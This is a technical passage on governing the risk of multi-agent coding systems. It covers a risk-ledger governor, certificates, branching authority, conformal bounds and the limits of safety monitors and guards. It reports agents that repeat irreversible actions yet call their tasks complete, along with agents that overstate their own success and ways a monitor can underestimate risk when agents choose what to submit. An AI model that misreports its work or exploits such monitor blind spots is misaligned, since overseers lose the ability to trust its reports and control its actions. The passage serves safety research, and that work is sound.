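Wang considers a coding agent that must repair a live service and creates sub-agents to diagnose the fault and draft a fix. These may create sub-agents of their own. Most only need to think and run tests, but at some point one asks to deploy code or read a password. Wang calls this an *activation*, the moment when a branch gets an action or permission that could cause a violation.

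Wang's scheme, Progressive Risk Vesting, lets agents create sub-agents freely and charges only for activations. It holds the episode budget in *escrow*, a shared balance that no sub-agent can copy. A separate program, the governor, controls the balance:

1. Start every agent and sub-agent with permissions that work only inside the sandbox.
2. When one of them requests an activation, record exactly who is asking and for what, so that nobody can alter the request after approval.
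3. Refuse any request that breaks a fixed rule, or ask a person to narrow it.
4. Work out a *conditional certificate*, an upper bound on the action's risk given everything known at that moment.
5. If the bound exceeds the remaining balance, refuse the request or ask for a narrower one.
6. Otherwise, subtract the bound from the balance and allow the action to run once.

This is close to the risk ledger that Huang and colleagues use for vehicles, except that here sandboxed steps use none of the budget and many agents can share one budget.

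The governor deducts an action's risk from the budget and approves the action in a single operation, before the action can have any effect. Suppose the balance is 0.3% and two sub-agents each request an action with a risk of 0.2%. If the governor deducted the charges afterwards, it could check both requests against the same 0.3% and approve both. A request that someone cancels before it takes effect uses none of the budget. Once the action has had a chance to do harm, the charge stands even if no harm occurred.

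A retry is a new activation with a new charge, even when the first attempt appears to have failed, because a deployment that times out may have gone through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested agents on faults of this kind and found that they repeated actions they couldn't undo, such as sending an email. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes that contained a duplicate, the agent still reported the task as completed. A second attempt can also be riskier than the first, since a migration that stopped halfway may have left the database in a state nobody planned for.

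Some requests are for a lasting permission, such as an hour of access to the production server. The certificate then has to cover everything the agent could do in that hour, or the governor has to approve each use separately. An action still draws on the budget if a person approves it. That seems right, because Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the requests that Claude Code showed them and became less attentive as the number of requests grew.

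An agent can share its balance with sub-agents. For example, an agent with 1% could keep 0.4% for its own actions and give two sub-agents 0.3% each. The total stays at 1% however many times the budget is divided, as long as no agent allocates more than it holds.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) treats Wang's charge as one possible component of a larger scheme. That scheme must also withdraw permissions from agents that have been replaced and prevent a rollback from recreating permissions that are no longer valid.

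### Why the total stays within the budget

Let Hᵢ be the event that activation i causes a violation, and aᵢ its charge. Write 𝓕ᵢ₋₁ for everything the governor knows just before it approves the activation, including earlier results and whatever information led an agent to make this request. A conditional certificate requires

$$\Pr(H_i \mid \mathcal{F}_{i-1}) \le a_i .$$

Wang's theorem is that if every certificate is valid and the charges in every run add up to no more than δ, then the probability of at least one violation is at most δ. For the first n activations, the proof is

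$$\Pr(H_1 \cup \dots \cup H_n) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(H_i) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Pr(H_i \mid \mathcal{F}_{i-1})\bigr] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\Bigr] \;\le\; \delta .$$

The first step is the union bound. The second holds because an event's probability is the average of its conditional probabilities over everything the governor might have learned by then. The third replaces each conditional probability with its charge, which is at least as large. The last holds because the total charge never exceeds δ in any run, so its average can't exceed δ either.

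If a run has fewer than n activations, the missing ones count as events that never happen and use none of the budget. The bound holds for every n, so it also covers a run with no fixed end.

The proof holds even if we don't know in advance how many sub-agents there will be or which of them will act. The charges can also depend on what has happened so far. If a rehearsal of the migration goes badly, the governor can raise the charge from 0.2% to 0.6% without invalidating the proof, provided that the balance covers it. Outcomes may depend on each other too, but each certificate has to account for that dependence. If one deployment has just failed, the certificate for a similar one must allow for the same fault.

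The theorem assumes that certificates are available and doesn't establish whether anyone can produce them for a coding agent. Wang warns that a score from a trained monitor is not automatically a certificate.

### Charging at creation or at activation

Charging for each sub-agent when its parent creates it would reserve budget for options the parent never deploys. Suppose the coding agent wants ten sub-agents to draft competing fixes and will deploy the best one, at a risk of 0.2%. Reserving 0.2% for each sub-agent would take 2%, and the agent's budget covers only five. With charging at activation, the agent can create all ten for a total charge of 0.2%.

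Wang proves that charging at activation is never worse, given the same sandbox, approval rules, computing limits and charge for each sub-agent. Let S be the sub-agents that a run creates and A those that it activates. Every member of A is also in S, so if bᵥ is the charge for sub-agent v,

$$\sum_{v \in A} b_v \;\le\; \sum_{v \in S} b_v \;\le\; \delta .$$

Any plan that fits the budget under the stricter rule therefore also fits when charges come later, with the same actions and the same risk. Charging later may also let the agent choose a better plan that the stricter rule would have excluded.

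The comparison assumes that the agent never gets its reservation back when it discards a sub-agent. A system that returned the reservation would lose much less, though its active sub-agents would still tie up budget that they might never use. The charges also have to match, so if the governor might assign a higher charge after seeing a sub-agent's work, the reservation has to cover the highest charge the governor could assign.

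Wang illustrates the benefit with 200,000 simulated episodes. In each, a parent gives several candidates a noisy score and activates the best-scoring one. The episode's result is that candidate's true quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus 0.004 for every candidate created. The budget is 5% and each charge is 1%. Wang used half the episodes to choose the number of candidates and the other half to measure the results.

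When every candidate draws on the parent's risk budget, the parent can create at most five, and the average result is 0.697. When only the activated candidate draws on it, the best number to create is 14, and the average result rises by 5.75% to 0.737. Both versions activate one candidate at a certified risk of 1%, so charging for every candidate lowers quality without improving safety. The size of the improvement follows from the numbers Wang chose, so we can infer little from it about real agents, and Wang doesn't present it as a measure of their safety.

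The simulation also assumes that a 1% charge stays valid no matter how the parent picks its candidate, but with real agents the choice itself can change the risk.

### The candidates a parent picks

Suppose half of all candidate actions carry no risk and the other half carry a risk of 2r. A monitor that can't tell them apart estimates the risk of every candidate as r. This estimate is correct on average, so testing the monitor on a random sample of candidates would reveal no problem.

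Now suppose the parent agent can tell which candidates are risky and activates only those. The monitor still reports r for each, but the true risk is 2r. If r is 0.1%, a 1% budget allows ten activations. Their true risks add up to 2%, and if they are independent, the chance of a violation is 1.98%.

This can happen even if the parent isn't malicious. When the coding agent's sub-agents look for a fix, the easy faults may need only a configuration change, so the requests for a migration come from the hard cases. A monitor tested on all faults would then underestimate the risk of the migrations that agents request.

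Several layers of agents can make the error larger. Suppose one candidate in eight carries a risk of 8r and the rest carry none, so the average is again r. If each of three layers passes on the half of the candidates that looks hardest, and that half always includes the risky ones, only the risky ones remain. The true risk of an activation is then eight times what the monitor reports.

The certificate therefore has to be conditional on the information that led to the request. A governor with access to the parent's reasons would charge 2r in the first example, and the budget would allow five activations instead of ten. A governor without access has to charge 2r for everything, which is safe but wasteful if the parent was choosing the harmless candidates. So the designer has to test a monitor on the actions that reach the governor, not only on all proposed actions, and test it again whenever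 the agents change how they choose.

### When authority spreads

A sub-agent that receives permission to act may create others that receive it too. Wang models this as a branching process, like the spread of an infection. Each agent with authority creates m sandboxed candidates on average, and each candidate receives authority with probability s. The *authority reproduction number* is

$$\mathcal{R}_A = m s ,$$

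the average number of new agents with authority for each existing one. An agent can create many helpers and keep this number low. With three candidates each, it stays below 1 as long as fewer than a third receive authority.

Suppose each agent with authority causes a violation with probability p, independently of the others. If h is the probability that the whole tree of agents causes none, then

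$$h = (1-p)\,\psi(h), \qquad \psi(h) = e^{\mathcal{R}_A (h-1)} .$$

Neither the first agent nor any of the trees that start from its sub-agents may cause a violation. The function ψ averages over the number of these trees, and the form here applies when that number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. If several values of h solve the equation, the largest is correct.

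For small p, the solution depends on the reproduction number 𝓡_A. Below 1, chains of authority die out, and the risk of the whole tree is about p/(1 − 𝓡_A). At exactly 1, the risk is about √(2p) in the Poisson case, which shrinks much more slowly than p. Above 1, a chain can go on forever. Such a chain will eventually cause a violation however small p is, so the risk can't fall below the probability of an endless chain.

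The first two columns of results below come from Wang's calculations, except for the middle figure in the second, which follows from the same equation. The last column applies the same model to a system with a ledger, where each activation is charged 0.2% and the 1% budget is enough for five.

| Reproduction number | Risk of a violation if p is 0.5% | Risk of a violation if p is 0.001% | Runs that would need more than five activations |
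|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 9.68% | 0.45% | 34% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% | 58% |

Making each action 500 times safer almost eliminates the risk in the first row and hardly changes it in the third. A designer of the third system would reduce risk more by granting authority less often than by improving the individual agents.

Wang describes the model as a diagnostic, and the calculations don't estimate the safety of any deployed agent. Real sub-agents often share a model and tools, so they may fail together. Real trees are also finite. Limiting depth removes the minimum risk in the third row, but doesn't by itself keep the risk within a given budget.

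The reproduction number also helps a designer set limits before a run. Below 1, the average number of agents with authority, including the first, is 1/(1 − 𝓡_A). If each costs r, the average total charge stays within the budget when

$$\mathcal{R}_A \le 1 - \frac{r}{\delta} .$$

With a charge of 0.2% and a budget of 1%, the limit is 0.8, which means five activations on average. Some runs will need many more, so the governor still has to check the balance every time.

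In a version of the model with several kinds of agent, Wang shows that an agent should keep granting authority to sub-agents until the extra value per unit of risk falls below the risk price λ. Like the earlier rule, this requires each extra grant to add less value per unit of risk than the one before.

If every certificate is valid, the ledger keeps the risk within 1% in all three rows of the table. With a reproduction number of 1.4, however, it does this by refusing at least one action in more than half of all runs, and some of those refusals could come halfway through a repair.

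## Do per-step guarantees still add up when errors share a cause?

Wang's proof allows violations to depend on each other, but it needs a bound on each action's risk given everything known at the time. A guarantee that holds on average over many cases is weaker but easier to get, and *split conformal prediction* is a standard way to produce one. Such guarantees still add up to a limit on the whole episode's risk, but that limit can be well above the true risk when several steps fail for the same reason.

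### A threshold from past cases

Suppose a model estimates the probabilities that each migration the coding agent proposes is safe or harmful. The designer has records of 999 past migrations and their true outcomes, none of which the model saw in training. The designer scores each migration as one minus the probability the model gave to its true outcome, so a high score means the model was badly wrong.

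The designer then sorts the scores and picks a threshold. With m past cases and a step allowance of δᵢ, the threshold is the score at rank

$$k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\delta_i) \rceil ,$$

counting from the smallest. For an allowance of 0.2%, that is the 998th of the 999 scores. For a new migration, the method lists every outcome whose score would be no higher than the threshold. It leaves out the true outcome only if the new score ranks among the top two of the thousand. If the new case is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, this happens at most 0.2% of the time.

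The agent can use this by running a migration only when the list contains "safe" and nothing else. A harmful migration then runs only if the list omits the true outcome, so the risk stays within the allowance. This limit holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although the agent will then have to stop more often.

The 0.2% is an average over all proposed migrations. If the agent runs only one proposal in ten, up to 2% of those it runs could be harmful. Small allowances also require many past cases, at least 499 for 0.2% and 19,999 for the 0.005% that each of 200 steps gets under an equal split. With fewer cases, the rank given by the formula is larger than the sample size, so every outcome goes on the list and the agent can never act.

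### Sums and products

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies how to combine per-step guarantees when language-model classifiers work in a chain and nobody can recalibrate them together, for example because they come from different vendors.

Let Eᵢ be the event that stage i misses the true answer. The sum bound is the union bound again, so the chance of any miss is at most the sum of the allowances. It needs only the average guarantee for each stage. The product bound is slightly tighter:

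$$\Pr(\text{no stage misses})\;\ge\;(1-\delta_1)(1-\delta_2)\cdots(1-\delta_n).$$

The product bound requires each stage to stay within its allowance among the runs in which every earlier stage was right, and split conformal prediction doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two stages each miss 5% of the time, but never in the same run. The second stage's misses all fall in the 95% of runs that the first stage got right, so its miss rate there is 5.26%, above its 5% allowance. The total risk is 10%, which exceeds the product bound of 9.75%.

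*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example with two steps that each succeed half the time. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the whole run succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the run never succeeds. Multiplying the two success rates gives a quarter in both cases. The sum bound puts the failure rate at no more than 100%, which holds in both cases and is exact when the steps need opposite results.

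When the per-step budgets are small, the product bound is barely tighter than the union bound, which is nearly exact if violations are independent. The union bound adds up the per-step risks, so it becomes useless when each step's risk is large. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) adds up one-step guarantees to bound the error of a longer forecast. With a 5% miss rate per step, that bound reaches 100% after 20 steps and no guarantee is left.

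Guarantees that hold on average are enough if the designer fixes the steps and their risk allowances in advance. If the amount of risk deducted for each step can change during the run, the ledger still needs Wang's conditional certificates, because the agent's choices can make risky cases more frequent.

### When errors coincide

For two steps with miss rates p₁ and p₂, let q be the chance that both miss in the same run. The total risk is then exactly

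$$\Pr(E_1\cup E_2)=p_1+p_2-q .$$

Suppose two steps each have a miss rate of 5%. If the misses are independent, the chance that both steps miss, q, is 0.25% and the total risk is 9.75%. With a correlation of 0.3, about the average in Li's experiment, q rises to 1.67% and the total risk falls to 8.33%. If the steps always miss together, the total risk is 5%. The sum bound is 10% in every case, so it overstates the risk when misses overlap but never understates it.

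Language-model errors seem to cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 8.9% right after an error and 3.1% after a correct step in the reasoning traces it analyses. Lin and colleagues found that errors also clustered in agents playing ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, but in a separate test on chains of questions, errors were positively correlated in only one of four conditions. These are ordinary mistakes, and grave violations may follow a different pattern.

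A shared cause makes the union bound over steps too pessimistic, but it also weakens any design that relies on two safeguards not failing together. Suppose two models each check a migration, and each lets through 5% of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of bad migrations pass both checks. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that rises to 1.67%, almost seven times as many. Li makes the same comparison for redundant systems.

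### Correcting for overlap

Subtracting the overlap between every pair of steps recovers the waste exactly when there are two steps, but with three or more it can underestimate the true risk. If three steps all fail in the same run, the sum counts that run three times and the three pairs remove it three times, so the total omits it. If the three steps always fail together, the estimated risk is zero. At the average correlation that Li measured, with a 10% budget split equally, the estimate reaches zero at eight steps.

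Pairwise failure rates can't determine the total risk of three or more steps. Li constructs two chains of three steps in which every step fails half the time and every pair fails together 27% of the time. The total risk is 73% in one chain and 96% in the other.

A valid correction subtracts fewer overlaps. Draw each step as a point and link pairs of points until all of them are connected, without making a loop. The result is a *spanning tree*, T, with n − 1 links. If qᵢⱼ is the chance that steps i and j both fail, then

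$$\Pr(E_1\cup\dots\cup E_n)\;\le\;\sum_i p_i-\sum_{(i,j)\in T} q_{ij}.$$

To see why, suppose three steps fail in a run. The tree has at most two links among them, because a third would close a loop. The sum counts the run three times and the correction removes it at most twice, so the run is still counted at least once. The same argument works for any number of failures.

In an example with made-up numbers, each of the coding agent's three grave actions causes a violation in 30 of 10,000 runs. The migration and the deployment both cause violations in 20 runs, the migration and the deletion in 10, and the deployment and the deletion in 10.

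| Method | Calculation | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Sum bound | 30 + 30 + 30 | 90 |
| Subtract every pair | 90 − 20 − 10 − 10 | 50 |
| Spanning tree with the largest overlaps | 90 − 20 − 10 | 60 |

If all three actions fail together in 10 of these runs, the true number is 60. The tree bound is then exact, and subtracting every pair gives a figure that is too low. Li proves that for three steps, no better upper bound is possible from the same information.

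The tree bound would save 0.3 percentage points of a 1% budget, which is more than the entire risk allotted to a migration. But the designer first has to show that the overlaps are real, and an audit with no joint failures can't rule out an overlap of zero. If the overlap is 0.1%, an audit needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one joint failure.

The designer could instead audit the total risk directly. Suppose it is 0.6% and the designer wants to show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%. Li's results imply that any method needs at least 1,400 runs to have a 95% chance of showing this, and a standard exact interval needs over 5,000. The agent would have to do these runs on copies of the service, since no owner would risk live databases to find out which failures coincide.

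### The intrusion-detection test

Li tested the bounds on a chain that detects attacks on computer networks. A language model first sorts traffic into one of five categories, then labels it as one of four variants of an attack. Li used six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two datasets, one with denial-of-service attacks and one with probes of connected devices. The budget for missing either label was 10%, with 5% for each stage.

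Over the 12 combinations, the chain covered both true labels in 92.7% of cases on average, against a target of 90%. One combination reached only 89.4%, which Li attributes to chance in the calibration sample. That is consistent with the guarantee, which holds only on average over such samples. But an operator deploys a single calibrated chain, which can exceed its risk budget for as long as it runs if its calibration sample was unlucky.

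The correlation between the stages' misses averaged 0.01 on the denial-of-service attacks and 0.58 on the probes. Li first reported an average of 0.78 but traced it to a flaw in the test. The second label was just another name for the first, so the two stages were bound to fail together.

Coinciding errors account for less than half of the unused budget. In Li's results, the chain misses 7.3% of the time against a 10% budget, which leaves 2.7 points unused. The two stages' miss rates add up to 8.4% on average, so overlap accounts for about 1.1 of those points. The other 1.6 or so are unused because the stages miss less often than their allowances permit.

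Li also looked for the shared cause by pairing the first stage of one model with the second stage of another. On the probes, the correlation was 0.51 whether or not the two stages used the same model, and it disappeared when Li shuffled the cases. So some cases seem to be hard for every model, and giving each step a different model probably wouldn't make the errors independent. But the measurement is imprecise, and the shared model could still explain up to about 30% of the correlation.

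To certify a limit below 10%, Li audited 3,500 cases from one dataset and 1,376 from the other. A joint audit, which records whether either stage missed, gave an average upper bound of 8.6%, which is 13.7% below the sum bound. Separate certificates for the two stages, corrected for their overlap, gave 9.9%, only 0.6% below the sum bound, because each certificate includes a margin for chance and the margins add up. An earlier joint audit of 397 and 109 cases gave a bound of 12.4%, which is worse than the sum bound. Even the larger joint audit brought only seven of the 12 combinations below 10%.

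Finally, Li moved each first-stage classifier to the other dataset without changing its threshold. In all 12 tests, the classifier missed the true label in all 2,000 cases. Two of the models still ranked the right label first about 78% of the time, but the thresholds had been set on traffic on which the models were almost certain. One threshold required a probability of 98.8%, but the model gave no true label a probability above 86.6%.

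This failure is easy to notice, because at least 96% of the lists were empty in every test. An agent that stops at an empty list would have got almost nothing done, but it would have done little damage. In one test, however, about 4% of the lists contained labels, all of them wrong, and an agent would have acted on them with no sign of an error.

### Does an equal split give the best guarantee?

Li proves that splitting the budget equally gives the best certified bound, which seems to contradict the case for unequal allowances. The proof uses the product bound, so it needs that bound's stronger assumption. If several numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are all equal, so the certified safety (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)⋯(1 − δₙ) is highest when every allowance is the same.

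The theorem is correct, but it makes very little difference here. Dividing the coding agent's 1% budget equally among its 20 charged actions certifies that 99.0047% of runs will be free of violations, while the split that gives each grave action 0.2% certifies 99.0043%. The equal split is better by 0.0004 of a percentage point, but it rules out the database migration. Under the sum bound, as Li points out, both splits certify exactly the same limit.

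The theorem maximises a bound on coverage but does not account for what the agent gains by taking a risk at each step, which the risk price measures. A designer can therefore use either bound to set the total risk budget and divide it among the steps according to that gain, while barely weakening the guarantee.

Li also compared ways of splitting the budget in the experiment. With a 10% budget, an equal split covered 92.3% of cases, the same as giving the first stage 7% and the second 3%. The reverse split covered 91.8%. With a 5% budget, the equal split covered 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more than the unequal splits. The two stages had similar miss rates, so the test favoured an equal split. Li notes that moving budget to a harder stage could improve actual coverage where the stages differ more.

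### Calibrating the whole run

A designer who can record complete runs doesn't have to divide the budget. In *PASC*, Kotte (2026) takes the worst stage score from each past run and uses these scores to set a single threshold. Every stage is within the threshold exactly when the worst one is, so one guarantee covers the whole chain without the union bound.

Kotte tested this on a chain that finds names in news text, matches them to entries in a knowledge base and assigns each a type. With a target of 90%, PASC covered all three stages in 96.4% of cases. An equal split under the union bound covered 93.4%, and calibrating each stage separately to 90% covered 86.5%. Kotte counts PASC's higher coverage as an advantage because its lists of possible answers weren't any longer. But a method meant to avoid waste should have come closer to 90%.

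Two other results fell short of their targets. PASC covered 76.6% against a target of 80%, and an unequal split that Kotte tuned for efficiency covered 83.4% against a target of 90%. Shortfalls this large should be very unlikely if the past and test cases were exchangeable, but one of Kotte's checks suggests that they were not. The name-finding stage, with a target of 90%, covered 86.0% of the test cases, but it covered 90.2% on average after Kotte pooled the past and test cases and reshuffled them. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the merits of unequal splits.

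Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply whole-run calibration to agents that retrieve documents and call tools. Each step j gets a risk score sⱼ between 0 and 1, for example from a check on whether a retrieved document supports the answer. The method combines these into a score for the run,

$$S = 1-\prod_j (1-s_j),$$

and accepts the run if S is at most λ. Otherwise the agent stops, tries again or asks a person. To choose λ, the designer takes m past runs with known outcomes and finds the highest value for which

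$$\frac{1+\text{number of failed runs that the rule would accept}}{m+1}\;\le\;\delta .$$

The guarantee needs neither independent steps nor accurate step scores, even though the formula for S looks like the episode risk of independent steps. Each complete run counts as one case, so the steps may depend on each other in any way as long as past and future runs are exchangeable. This method also needs much less data than dividing the budget. If the rule accepts no failed runs, 99 past runs are enough for a budget of 1%.

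In the paper's most realistic test, an agent answers questions from retrieved passages and sometimes calls a counting tool. Halfway through, the tasks become much harder. The target was to accept failed runs in at most 8% of tasks. After the change, a rule based only on the final answer accepted failed runs in 35.5% of tasks, and a fixed whole-run rule did so in 22.9%. The fixed rule's guarantee no longer applied because the tasks had changed. The full method gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current one and becomes stricter when there are few of them. It reduced the rate to 5.5% but intervened in 86.4% of tasks.

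By Opoku and Banahene's definition, that 5.5% is a share of all tasks. The method accepted only 13.6% of tasks, so about 40% of the runs it accepted had failed. The fixed rule did much better in a milder simulation. Over 20 repetitions, it accepted failed runs in 2.4% of tasks after the change, compared with 11.0% for the final-answer rule. None of these tests used a commercial language model or real deployment traffic.

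The rule also makes its decision at the end of a run, which is too late if the agent has already deleted a database. ToolChain-CRC includes an alarm that can go off earlier, but its guarantee limits false alarms, not missed violations. A coding agent would have to update S before each action and stop before the first action that would raise S above λ. The calibration would then have to count every violation before the stop, including those in runs that never finish. Such a system would work much like a risk ledger, except that its entries wouldn't have to be true probabilities.

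*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also calibrates on complete runs, to stop coding agents that are likely to fail. Its monitor tracks simple warning signs, such as a repeated action or a failed tool call, and intervenes once enough have accumulated. On a set of real software repairs, it cut the text the model processed by 34%, but it intervened in 13.6% of the runs that should have been left alone. The guarantee assumes exchangeability separately for runs that need intervention and runs that don't. It should therefore still hold if runs go wrong more or less often, but not if they start to go wrong in different ways.

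### A new kind of task

Whole-run calibration suits a service that handles the same kind of job repeatedly and can find out afterwards which runs failed. It can't give a guarantee for a new kind of task, because there are no past runs to calibrate on.

A threshold based on short runs of a task could be too loose for the same actions in a longer run. Zhao gave two open reasoning models the same problems at two lengths, one with twice as many steps. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the shared first steps in the longer version. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read.

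Dividing the budget helps with new tasks because the sum bound can combine guarantees for separate actions, even if no agent has ever performed them together. For example, a designer who has never seen a particular repair may still have records of 500 migrations from other jobs, which is just enough to support an allowance of 0.2% for a migration. The designer must still assume that a migration is no riskier in the new repair than in the old jobs. Actions with no such records need a risk estimate from another source.

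## Can anyone supply per-action risk estimates good enough to spend from?

Before the coding agent runs its database migration, someone has to supply an upper bound on the probability that this migration, on this database in its present state, will cause a violation, so that it can be subtracted from the 1% risk budget. A ranking isn't enough. If a model scores the migration 8 out of 10 for risk and the deployment 4, the operator knows which to check first, but the 8 could mean a 0.2% chance of a violation or a 20% chance.

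Robotics engineers get their bound from a noise model. From two hundred measurements of a vehicle's position error, they can estimate its standard deviation to within about 10%, then use the Gaussian formula to calculate the chance of an error far larger than any they measured. There is no comparable model for software agents. A designer can't work out how often an agent will delete the wrong table by counting how often it misspells a variable name, and so has to estimate the rate of such disasters by counting them directly.

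### How many clean trials a bound needs

If an action's true risk is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a risk of p with 95% confidence, the designer needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} .$$

| Risk to support | Trials needed with no violation | Trials needed with one violation | Time for the clean trials at one per working day |
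|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (the migration) | 1,500 | 2,370 | 6 years |
| 0.031% (a grave action under the severity-weighted budget) | 9,600 | 15,200 | 38 years |
| 0.005% (an equal share among 200 steps) | 60,000 | 94,900 | 240 years |

Split conformal prediction needs fewer cases, but its guarantee holds only on average. The figures in the table are for a single bound. To be 95% confident that the bounds on all 20 charged actions hold at once, the designer needs 99.75% confidence in each bound, which takes about 6/p trials, twice the number in the table.

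The trials also have to be of the same kind of action as the one being estimated. A record of 60,000 clean tool calls doesn't support a bound of 0.005% for an agent's migrations. If 1% of those calls were grave, the record contains 600 grave actions and supports a bound of 0.5% for them. Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls contained about 8,000 that appeared irreversible. Even if none of those had done any harm, they would support a bound of only about 0.04% for irreversible calls as a group, and that group includes actions quite unlike migrations, such as emails to customers.

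Trials on easier cases are misleading in the same way. A thousand migrations of small tables at night are weak evidence about the risk of migrating a large table under heavy traffic. The count of trials also restarts with a new version of the model, unless someone can show that it is at least as safe as the old one.

### How errors in the estimates carry through

Let aᵢ be the charge for action i, and fᵢ the factor by which its true risk exceeds the charge. By the union bound, the episode risk is at most

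$$\sum_i f_i\,a_i .$$

If every action's true risk is three times its estimate, a 1% budget permits a total risk of about 3%. If that ratio varies between actions, the total depends on the average ratio, weighted by each action's estimated risk, so the same proportional error matters far more for the migration than for a configuration file.

Errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If half of the 1% budget goes to actions whose risk is three times the estimate and half to actions whose risk is a third of it, the total risk is 1.67%.

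Estimation errors do more harm when the agent chooses the action with the lowest estimate. Suppose there are five ways to carry out the migration, all with a true risk of 0.2%, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low. An agent that picks the lowest estimate will deduct 0.067% from its risk budget for a 0.2% risk 31 times out of 32.

The worst mistake is to rate a dangerous action as harmless. Suppose the old backups turn out to be the only copies of some data, so deleting them carries a 2% risk, but the screening program assigns the deletion zero risk, as it would for reading a log. The ledger still shows a total risk of at most 1%, when the true upper bound is 3%. Multiplying every estimate by a safety factor wouldn't help, because the estimate for the deletion would still be zero.

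### Agents' estimates of their own success

Much of the evidence on agents' estimates concerns task success, which is easier to measure than violations. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models from late 2025 the same 100 difficult coding tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each finished patch and estimated the probability that it was correct.

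| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Actual failures per predicted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 1.9 |

An error factor of three is realistic, at least for models of that generation. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, but didn't remove it.

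Recalibration can make estimates right on average, but it does little to separate risky actions from safe ones. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard correction that refits stated probabilities to actual results cut the average gap between the two from 42 points to 1. But the original estimates hardly separated good patches from bad ones. Given one of each, the model rated the good one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. After the correction, it would therefore give nearly every patch a probability close to 35%, which is almost useless for deciding which action should get more of the budget.

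Other tests find somewhat more information in agents' confidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same overconfidence in three methods of asking agents how sure they are. It still treats the scores as useful for ranking, but not as probabilities until they are recalibrated. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search and similar tools make agents overconfident, because what they retrieve is often unreliable.

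Lin, Lan and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a simple baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. A designer who checks calibration with one overall average could therefore miss that too little risk is deducted from the budget for those steps.

### Spotting the dangerous step

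Several groups have tested whether models can recognise an agent's violations, as distinct from its ordinary failures. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 agent runs, averaging 24 steps, in which nobody attacks the agent. The researchers had a language model write 536 of these and reconstructed the other 60 from patterns found in safety audits of office agents. In the risky runs, the agent makes a serious mistake of its own, such as sending a payment without confirming the recipient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well at telling risky runs from safe ones, with an average F1 score of 80 out of 100. F1 combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

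Finding the dangerous step was much harder. On the strictest measure, which also requires the model to name the type of mistake from a list of twelve, the best score in the main comparison was 36.7. That score understates how well the models would do here, because the type of mistake doesn't matter for a ledger. Without that requirement, the best models scored almost 60. But the test accepts any answer within three steps of the right one, which is too generous for a program that has to assign risk to one particular action. Even with that leeway, the model that found the largest share of the risky steps missed about a third of them.

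A governor also has to decide before the run's outcome is known. Wang, Hou and colleagues came closer to this condition by cutting off each risky run just after its first risky action and mixing the shortened runs with unfinished safe ones. The best average F1 fell to 64. GPT-5.5 achieved it, and its scores imply that it flagged about 45% of the risky runs and 13% of the safe ones.

Newer models do better on other tests. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *AgentDoG2* (2026) asked models to judge whether single steps were safe, yes or no, before the agent carried them out. Each model's score was the share of safe steps or the share of unsafe steps it judged correctly, whichever was lower. The best model, a small one trained for the job, averaged 94% over three benchmarks, compared with 93.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 82.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The best score on the hardest benchmark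 was 87.9%.

A verdict isn't a probability, but a designer can turn it into one if they know how often the agent proposes something unsafe. Suppose 1% of proposed actions are unsafe and the screen judges 94% of each kind correctly. The risk of an action that passes is then

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.06}{0.01 \times 0.06 + 0.99 \times 0.94} \approx 0.064\% .$$

That is a large improvement on 1%, but 20 such actions add up to 1.3%, which is over budget. With the accuracy from the hardest benchmark, they add up to 2.8%. The 0.064% is also only an average over the actions that pass, and it depends on the assumed 1%.

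### Calibrated scores

Two recent systems give each action a score and calibrate it against past cases. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a guard that takes about 25 milliseconds per action. A small neural network keeps a running summary of the episode and predicts how the proposed action will change it. The network uses that prediction to produce one score for immediate hazard and another for danger that builds up over several steps. The guard blocks an action if the immediate hazard score is too high, and interrupts the run if a combination of the two scores is too high.

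The second score isn't a probability, although both scores lie between 0 and 1. Its training target is 1 at the hazardous step and shrinks with distance before that step, at a rate the designers chose, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of any event.

Lin, Yu and colleagues take the highest score from each of a set of safe runs and set the threshold so that few new safe runs should exceed it. This calibration limits false alarms but not missed hazards, which the ledger would have to cover, so it doesn't supply the missing probability.

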